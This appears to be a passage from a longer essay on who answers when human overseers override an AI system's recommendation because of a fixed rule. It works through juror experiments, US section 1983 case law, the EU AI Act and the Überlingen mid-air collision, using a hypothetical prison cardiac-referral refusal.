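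A health service might go further and forbid staff to use a model at all. Dratsch's figures suggest when this would help. If 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). If they could manage 70 per cent unaided (an invented figure), a ban would improve their work. If only 5 per cent of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists reacted to them in the same way, they would be right about 77 per cent of the time, and a ban would make their work worse. The service would therefore need to know how well its staff did without the model.

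The 60-day rule is a poor guard against automation bias because it puts nothing in place of the model's advice. An administrator might say that she left the file closed so that the model could not sway her, and the EU AI Act does call for overseers of high-risk systems to be aware of this bias. Her argument would be good if she had first asked the prison doctor to examine the man. If nobody examined him, she avoided relying too much on the model only by not considering his heart at all.

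### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment until the patient died. Each participant read one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often the system was wrong.

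Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed without AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty". The radiologist had made the same mistake each time, but the alert made it look more avoidable.

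When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI system once they know it makes mistakes. If ten in eleven alerts are false, the prison administrator's lawyer would therefore want jurors to know. That argument would help an administrator who doubted the alert more than one who never considered it.

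In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested whether the order of work mattered. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the alert, or read it first without AI and then again with the alert. In both versions, the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

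The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) for the radiologist who read it twice. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort, or for forming an independent view before seeing the alert. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because reading the scan twice involved both.

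If jurors are harsher on one reading than on two, they might be harsher still on an administrator who never opens the file. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and refusing a referral can look like inaction. None of these studies included an official with no medical training, so how jurors would judge the administrator remains a guess.

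### Doctors who chose between the AI and standard care

An earlier experiment more closely resembles a conflict between a model and a rule. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 the extent to which a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

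They took the survey in March 2020, well before most people had used a chatbot. Tobia and colleagues analysed about 1,350 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans, and in 2023 and 2024 with 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on experts whom the court appoints. Average ratings were as follows, with the 2020 results from Tobia and colleagues in the first column:

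| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German doctors in the third row, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

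In every group, people gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to provide standard care, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller in the later American survey, at 0.7 points compared with 1.9 in the earlier one, though the two surveys worded the question slightly differently.

The last row of the table is the closest to a rule-based override, because the doctor gave the normal dose although the AI had recommended an unusual one for this patient. In 2020 people rated her decision as slightly less reasonable than accepting the unusual dose, even though hers was standard care. In the later surveys the two ratings were statistically equivalent, and among Americans any difference was probably smaller than 0.4 points.

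But standard care is a very different kind of rule from a 60-day limit, because it rests on medical evidence and a doctor can depart from it for a particular patient. The experiments also varied only what the doctor did, not why she did it. Participants could easily have assumed that a doctor who gave the standard dose had considered the patient and thought the AI was wrong, which would make her decision a case-based override.

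None of the juror studies compares a doctor who rejected the AI's advice after considering the patient with one who rejected it because a rule required her to. Researchers could test whether jurors treat the two differently by changing a sentence or two in the story. Jurors might excuse the doctor who followed the rule because she had little choice, or blame her more because she had not thought about the patient.

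Even a clear result would not settle whether she was legally at fault. Real jurors usually hear opposing experts, but participants in these experiments did not. They answered questions about reasonable care, which matters in a negligence claim, but a claim of deliberate indifference also requires proof of what the official knew. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, the *Nature Health* study cannot predict outcomes in real cases.

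### Overseers with only one choice

People who apply a rule often say they had no choice, and an experiment suggests that restricting people's choices makes them feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose any of the six, or only the four, two or one that a simulated AI system had not greyed out as unsafe. They could also reject every action.

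In the first nine flights, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their own responsibility and that of the AI system and its developer.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between having two actions and having six, so what seems to matter is having some choice at all. Those with one action didn't hold the developer any more responsible. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they blamed the AI more.)

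In this experiment, an AI removed the options and the human mostly went along with it. In the prison, a rule removes the option that the AI recommends. An administrator whose screen offers only "refuse" would probably feel much the same as someone given only one drone action, but this is an inference. A rule may relieve people of more responsibility than an AI does, since they can assume that someone senior thought about it, or of less, if they can ask that person for an exception.

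Feeling less responsible does not make a person less responsible. Participants who had only one action available could not have saved the drone on the last flight, but the administrator could still have telephoned the prison doctor, even if the referral screen had no button for it. Staff who feel they have no choice may stop thinking of such alternatives.

Faas and colleagues also warn designers against pseudo-choices, which are choices that cannot affect the outcome. The option to reject every action in the drone task was one, and participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. An appeal form that nobody reads would be another. Managers could point to the form as proof that the administrator had a choice, even though she knew that using it would change nothing.

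### Deferring to the model for self-protection

The juror studies give doctors a reason to follow the model even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The doctor's caution then leads to needless tests and anxiety for patients and raises the cost of healthcare.

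The incentive is strong because the two mistakes have very different consequences for the doctor. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and nine of them are ill, as can happen when 1 per cent of the people it screens have the condition. If the doctor refers all 100, she sends 91 healthy people for tests, and few of them will sue her. If she dismisses all 100, she misses nine sick people, and most jurors may side with any who sue. If she cares only about lawsuits, she will refer everyone the model flags, including patients whom her examination has shown to be healthy.

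Many doctors worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some hospitals keep permanent records of what the AI found on each image, so a patient's lawyer can easily tell if a doctor disagreed with it.

A doctor who follows a model she thinks is wrong, in order to protect herself, can look exactly like a doctor with automation bias in the records. This is a fairly minor fault if it only leads to an unnecessary scan. It would be much worse if she gave a patient five times the usual dose of chemotherapy, believing it would harm the patient, because she thought jurors might be kinder to a doctor who followed the AI. She would be reckless, whereas a colleague who gave the same dose because she trusted the model too much might only be negligent. Tobia and colleagues make the related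 point that a large enough risk of harm could and should outweigh the legal incentive to accept advice.

When a model recommends a referral that a rule forbids, a prison administrator can protect herself by following the model or the rule, but not both. She will probably follow the rule, because her managers may notice a forbidden referral within days, whereas a lawsuit over a refused one might come years later or never.

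If an administrator has looked at the heart tracing and doubts the model, the same fear gives her another reason to cite the rule instead of her doubts, because people may question whether she was qualified to disagree on medical grounds. But she may be giving up her best defence if real jurors, like those in the follow-up study, are more lenient towards people who had formed their own view.

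## Dividing accountability between overseer, rule-maker and deployer

A prison administrator who cites the 60-day rule to protect herself still has a choice. Suppose instead that the health service's software accepts only "refuse" for anyone within 60 days of release, and nobody in the service has authority to make an exception. After the prisoner's heart attack, investigators will find the administrator's name on the refusal and may look no further.

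### The last name on the file

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failure, whether accidentally or intentionally. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

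Elish's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that newspapers blamed human error and concentrated on the operators, neglecting the designers, managers and regulators.

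The administrator is in a slightly different position, because the cardiac model was right. Blaming her would protect the 60-day rule and its author rather than the technology. But she attracts the blame for much the same reason, since she was the last person to act and the easiest to identify.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a human to an automated decision without saying what that person should do. They list nine possible roles. The human can correct the system's mistakes, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or bear responsibility for the outcome. The human can also serve as a sign that something has been done, slow the system down, keep a job that might otherwise be automated, or help the public deal with the system.

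These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas someone who explains decisions only needs to understand them. A person whose job is to take the blame (a "liability sponge", in Elish and Tim Hwang's phrase) needs no power. Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state the intended role or require the system's designers to state it. Designers who did so accurately might be supervised less, and those who refused might be fined or presumed in court to have acted in bad faith.

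The administrator's role under the 60-day rule is unclear. The list of corrections includes adjusting a recommendation to someone's circumstances, which she cannot do if the release date decides every case. Software could compare 40 days with 60 without her. If the health service cannot say what she adds, it may be employing her mainly so that it can name someone as responsible for refusals.

Crootof and colleagues think a human might legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The administrator had the information on her screen, and probably the time. She had no power to approve the referral and no medical training to judge it. By this test she is not responsible for the refusal, but she may be responsible for what she did after clicking the button.

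### Following orders

Many people would say that an official who knows a man may die cannot excuse herself by pointing to a rule. International criminal law has a similar principle for far graver wrongs. Under the Nuremberg Principles, which a United Nations commission drafted in 1950, a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

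In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that an official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she was neither ignorant nor under compulsion. The involvement of other people does not in itself excuse her. Thompson objected that when many people contribute to a decision, blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation, lets off individuals who could have acted differently.

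This objection is strong if the administrator understood the alert. The software stopped her from approving the referral, but she could still have phoned the prison doctor, told a guard that the man might need an ambulance, or told her manager that the rule was blocking an urgent case. None of these steps breaks the rule, and most take a few minutes. She might have lost her job for disobeying the rule, which would be some excuse for obeying it, but she had no such excuse for saying nothing.

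The objection is weaker if she sees hundreds of alerts and most are false. She cannot call about all of them, and she has not been trained to choose among them. Reporting the problem to her manager might then be all anyone can reasonably ask of her. If she has reported it and nothing has changed, most of the responsibility for the next refusal lies with the people who ignored her.

American civil rights law has no general defence of following orders either. In *Colwell*, the claim against the prison system's medical director went ahead because he had personally rejected the appeal. But the law also lets people sue some of the institutions that gave the orders.

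### Suing the institution in the United States

If the invented prison belonged to an American county, the man's main legal route would be section 1983, a federal statute from 1871 that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using government power. His lawyers would have to prove several things, and none of the leading cases on those points involved AI.

They would start with *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978). New York City departments had forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. The Supreme Court held that people can sue a local government under the statute, but only when its own policy or custom caused the harm. A county is not liable merely because it employs a wrongdoer. The 60-day rule is a policy, and like New York's, it ignores the medical needs of the person it affects.

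*Monell* does not extend to states. In *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), the Court held that neither a state nor its agencies count as a "person" under section 1983, so a prisoner cannot sue them for damages under that section. A prisoner in a state system can ask a judge to order officials to change a rule, but to get damages he has to sue individuals, as the Illinois prisoners sued Willard Elyea.

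The lawyers must next show that the rule was county policy. This is easy if the county board adopted it, but a single official can also make policy. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), a county prosecutor told deputies to force their way into a doctor's clinic, and his one instruction counted as county policy because he had final authority over the matter. State law determines who has such authority. In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), four justices added that having discretion does not make an official a policymaker. When senior officials approve a subordinate's decision, it becomes policy only if they also approve the reason for it.

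The administrator is therefore unlikely to be a policymaker, even if her refusals are final for the prisoners. Whoever wrote the 60-day rule may be one, if the county left medical policy to them. A manager who reads an appeal and upholds the refusal because of the release date might also bind the county, but only if he or she has final authority over referrals.

If a policy orders something unconstitutional, the lawyers usually need no further proof that the county was at fault. But a policy of refusing routine referrals near release is probably lawful, so they would have to rely on the fact that nobody had provided for urgent cases or taught staff to recognise them.

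The leading case on omissions like these is *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989). Police in Canton, Ohio, arrested Geraldine Harris, who spoke incoherently at the station and slumped to the floor. Nobody called a doctor. The city left shift commanders to decide whether a prisoner needed medical care, but there was evidence that it had not trained them for this. The Supreme Court held that a city is liable for poor training only if the failure shows deliberate indifference to people's rights and caused the injury. It later said in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) that claimants ordinarily need to show a pattern of similar violations, though a single violation may be enough if the danger was highly predictable.

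Canton's shift commanders resemble overseers whose employer gives them an AI system and no training, but unlike the administrator, they had real discretion. Training her to recognise urgent cases would not have let her approve the referral, because her software would still have accepted only "refuse". This weakens a complaint that she was not trained and strengthens a complaint that she had no route for exceptions. Training might still matter if it would have taught her to telephone a doctor.

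Finally, the administrator and the rule's author can both claim qualified immunity from damages, but the county cannot, because the Supreme Court denied this protection to local governments in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980).

The same refusal can therefore have very different results for each of them. The table assumes that the author had final authority over medical policy and that the referral would have prevented the heart attack:

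| Facts | Administrator | Rule's author | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not realise the man was in danger, but the author knew the rule would stop urgent referrals | Not liable | Probably liable, unless immune | Probably liable |
| Both knew of the danger, but no earlier case had made the law clear enough | Immune | Immune | Probably liable |
| The rule had a working exception route for urgent cases, and she knew of the danger but did not use it | Probably liable, unless immune | Not liable | Not liable |

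In the first row, the administrator's ignorance protects only her.

A county still cannot be liable if nobody's rights were violated, as the Supreme Court said in *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986), after a jury had cleared the only officer it considered. But an institution's own choices can violate someone's rights. Nicholas Glisson, who had survived throat cancer and needed complicated care, died 37 days after entering Indiana's prison system. The prisons' private medical provider had no protocol for coordinating the treatment of chronically ill prisoners. In *Glisson v. Indiana Department of Corrections* (2017), the full Seventh Circuit held that a jury could find the company liable even if no individual doctor or nurse was.

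### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer in advance. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must design it so that a person can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system if necessary. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months.

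Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs within the deployer's organisation. Research suggests that its causes include individual motivation and working conditions, which the provider does not control. A provider that puts a warning on the screen, for instance, still cannot stop a prison from giving one nurse 300 files a day.

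Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the duty is easy to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied on a system too much, an inspector needs to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law, which now requires only awareness of automation bias, should regulate that risk directly.

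A fixed rule such as the 60-day limit exposes the same weakness. Even if the supplier of the cardiac model met every design requirement in Article 14, the health service could still make the overseer's judgement irrelevant. Crootof and colleagues made a related criticism of the 2021 draft of the Act, which seemed to make overseers responsible for both correcting errors and protecting people's dignity, and treated harm to fundamental rights as a kind of product safety problem.

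Neither article applies yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), it left the Act's general application date unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as migration and employment. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. In Europe, the earlier date would probably apply to a tool like ICE's and the later one to the cardiac model.

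Even then, very little in the Act will restrain unjustified overrides. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to reject an output, but it does not require her to have a good reason. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably prone to others. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion or the habit of applying a rule without reading the recommendation.

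Articles 14 and 26 may help indirectly. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a refusal that leaves a sick man untreated hardly does that. But the article covers risks from using the AI system, and here the danger came from ignoring it. The argument from Article 26 is better, because the article requires overseers to have "authority", and one who may only refuse does not obviously have it. A deployer could reply that the word means authority over the system rather than over the hospital budget.

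Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers base on an AI system's output. A deployer might argue that a decision against the output was not based on it. The article also covers only the stand-alone category, so it probably would not apply to a cardiac model regulated as a medical device.

If an overseer has to write three paragraphs to reject the model's recommendation but can accept it with one click, she will accept more bad advice. That is a good reason not to make her justify every disagreement. A rule that rejects thousands of recommendations is different, because its author can justify it once. The Act could have required deployers to justify blanket rules without making any single override harder. It does not, so prisoners would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or the rules on how public authorities use their discretion.

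### The collision over Überlingen

A similar division of responsibility has arisen in aviation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died, including 52 Russian schoolchildren.

Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. It worked, and the Boeing's pilots descended as instructed. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but at about the same time the air traffic controller in Zurich told them to descend, and they followed him. The cockpit recording, in an appendix to the official report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, includes the remarks "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down". The Boeing's crew told the controller about their descent only 13 seconds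 before the collision.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) names two immediate causes. The controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against TCAS's advice. The report also calls the regulations and instructions on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS was designed on the assumption that crews will always follow its advice, but according to FlightGlobal, the Tupolev's flight manual, Russian regulations and the manufacturer's guidance also referred crews to visual avoidance and controllers' instructions. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported soon after the accident that Russian authorities put a controller's commands above TCAS's advice. The crew were therefore at least partly following rules when they overrode TCAS.

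The controller, Peter Nielsen, was alone at his workstation because a colleague was on an authorised break. The BFU found that managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years. Maintenance had also disabled some of the equipment. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed Nielsen, so no court judged his conduct.

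Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. In September 2007 a court near Zurich convicted three managers, who received suspended one-year sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project, whom it fined. (Reports of the fine vary. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) gives 13,500 francs and 90 days in jail, while The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives 150 francs. Ninety daily fines of 150 francs would come to exactly 13,500, which probably explains the confusion.)

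The court acquitted the other four, including the controller on his break. One reason, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), was that working alone in light traffic had been common practice. That practice did not excuse the managers who had allowed it. They had denied guilt and blamed the controllers, but the judge, Rainer Hohler, said that none of the accused could excuse themselves "with the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster", as The Irish Times reported.

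The court's approach suits the cardiology case in this respect, because the 60-day rule is also a practice that managers chose and junior staff followed. But the comparison is limited, because the Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between two conflicting instructions, while the administrator had time to make a phone call. Unlike the referral system, TCAS also coordinates its advice to the two aircraft, so a crew that ignores it can make the other crew's correct response dangerous.

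According to SKYbrary, prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide because he had not known how the night shifts worked and had no "direct responsibility" for them. A chief executive who knows less about front-line work may therefore be safer from prosecution. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports a civil ruling that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's airline because it had never effectively transferred the task of securing its airspace to its contractor, Skyguide. A health service that buys a model, or hires a company to run its referrals, should not assume that its responsibility has passed to the supplier.

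### Making responsibility traceable

A deployer can make it easier to find out who was responsible for a refusal. The evidence on which practices help comes mainly from lawsuits and accidents, because few experiments have tested them.

Every rule that can override a recommendation should have a named owner who receives reports about its effects. The Illinois prisoners could sue over the hepatitis rule because they knew Elyea had introduced it. In New York, ICE denied that its no-release policy existed, and the plaintiffs had to infer it from statistics. Naming an owner would also make it harder for someone in the position of Skyguide's head to say he did not know.

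A rule's owner should have to answer for it even if adopting it was reasonable. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a similar idea for people who set the limits within which an AI agent acts. They argue that these people owe an explanation for what follows, whether or not they were at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. A rule for staff differs from limits on software because staff can question it, but the rule's author had the same chance to plan ahead. Requiring an explanation from someone who was not at fault is also much easier to accept than punishing them.

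The overseer should also record the reason for each override when making it, and say whether that reason concerns the person or a rule. A category alone is not enough, since federal probation officers often filed policy reasons as discretionary. Records also don't guarantee better decisions. ICE's New York office kept refusing nearly everyone after the settlement required its officers to fill in worksheets.

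People may be more careful when they know they will have to answer for a decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. The experiment studied people trusting a machine too much, so it is unclear whether accountability would also make them question a rule, especially if their managers judge them on how well they follow it.

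Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose recording "decision–action lineage", the whole chain from the original data through the recommendation and the decision to its effect. For the cardiology referral, the most useful parts of this record would be the model's original output, the version of the rule in force, and what happened to the man. The proposal is sensible, but they do not show that such records prevent harm.

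An exception route makes responsibility clearer and allows some correct recommendations to be followed despite the rule. If the administrator can send an urgent file to a doctor and does not, the failure is hers. If she sends it and the doctor rejects it, the doctor has to explain why. The service should count how many requests succeed to check that the route works in practice.

Audits can find harm that individual overseers never see. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages. Crootof and colleagues cite a later review that found 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that involved a human, 44 per cent were still wrong, so an audit has to check the human decisions too.

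For the 60-day rule, an auditor would take a random sample of refused referrals and have a cardiologist examine the patients, including those who have left prison. The sample must be large enough to find rare problems. If a share *p* of the refused patients are seriously ill, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 9 per cent of refused patients are ill, an auditor who checks 32 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one who is ill. If only 1 per cent are ill, the auditor needs to check 299 for the same chance. A sample of 50 would then include no ill patients about 60 per cent of the time, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the rule was harmless. Checking every refusal that the model marked as urgent, plus a random sample of the rest, takes less work.

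Finally, the service should decide in advance what will make it reconsider the rule. According to Crootof and colleagues, American railway regulations require companies to keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance, so that someone can later check those assumptions. Whoever wrote the 60-day rule could similarly state, "We assume that prison doctors will catch urgent cases." One refused patient who needs emergency treatment would then be enough to start a review.

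Aviation shows what can happen when rule-makers respond too slowly. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The international rules were still unclear 17 months later, when the same conflict arose over Überlingen and two aircraft collided.

### Who answers for the cardiology refusal

Suppose the administrator saw "urgent: cardiac" and understood it. She could not approve the referral, but she had the prison doctor's telephone number and did not use it. The rule-maker had written the rule to reduce the use of escorts, expecting it to block referrals for about 20 seriously ill people a year. Six months earlier, a doctor had warned the rule-maker about a similar case, but the rule stayed the same. The health service never checked what happened to refused patients. The supplier's model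 worked as advertised.

| Who | What they could have done | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Telephoned the prison doctor | Her silence after the refusal |
| Rule's author | Exempted urgent cases, at the latest after the warning | The rule, and the refusal it required |
| Health service | Named a reviewer, checked on refused patients | The lack of any exception route or audit |
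| Supplier | Nothing that would have changed the result | An explanation of the model's output, if investigators ask |

I expect most people would blame the author most, because the author knew most about the danger, could have removed it, and had months to do so. The administrator is still to blame for not making the call. The author's bad behaviour does not reduce her blame, because blame is not a fixed amount divided among the guilty.

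Compensation is different, because the prisoner should not receive the same money twice. In England he might not have to settle who was most at fault, since an employer is normally liable for negligence its employees commit at work. In the United States the division matters more. If the prison belongs to a county, his lawyers would probably focus on the county, which has no immunity. If it belongs to a state, they would have to sue the author and the administrator as individuals and overcome each one's immunity.

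Small changes in the facts would change who is responsible. If the administrator had telephoned the doctor, and the doctor had promised to see the man but forgotten, the doctor would bear much of the blame and she would bear little. If the supplier had hidden the word "urgent" by mistake, it would be responsible for that, and the service would have to say whether anyone had tested the screen before using it.

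The doctor who gave the warning six months earlier was right to do so, but may not have done enough. If the author never replied, the doctor could have written to the author's manager or to the prison inspectorate. How much that omission matters depends partly on whether the service had told its doctors where to send an unanswered warning.
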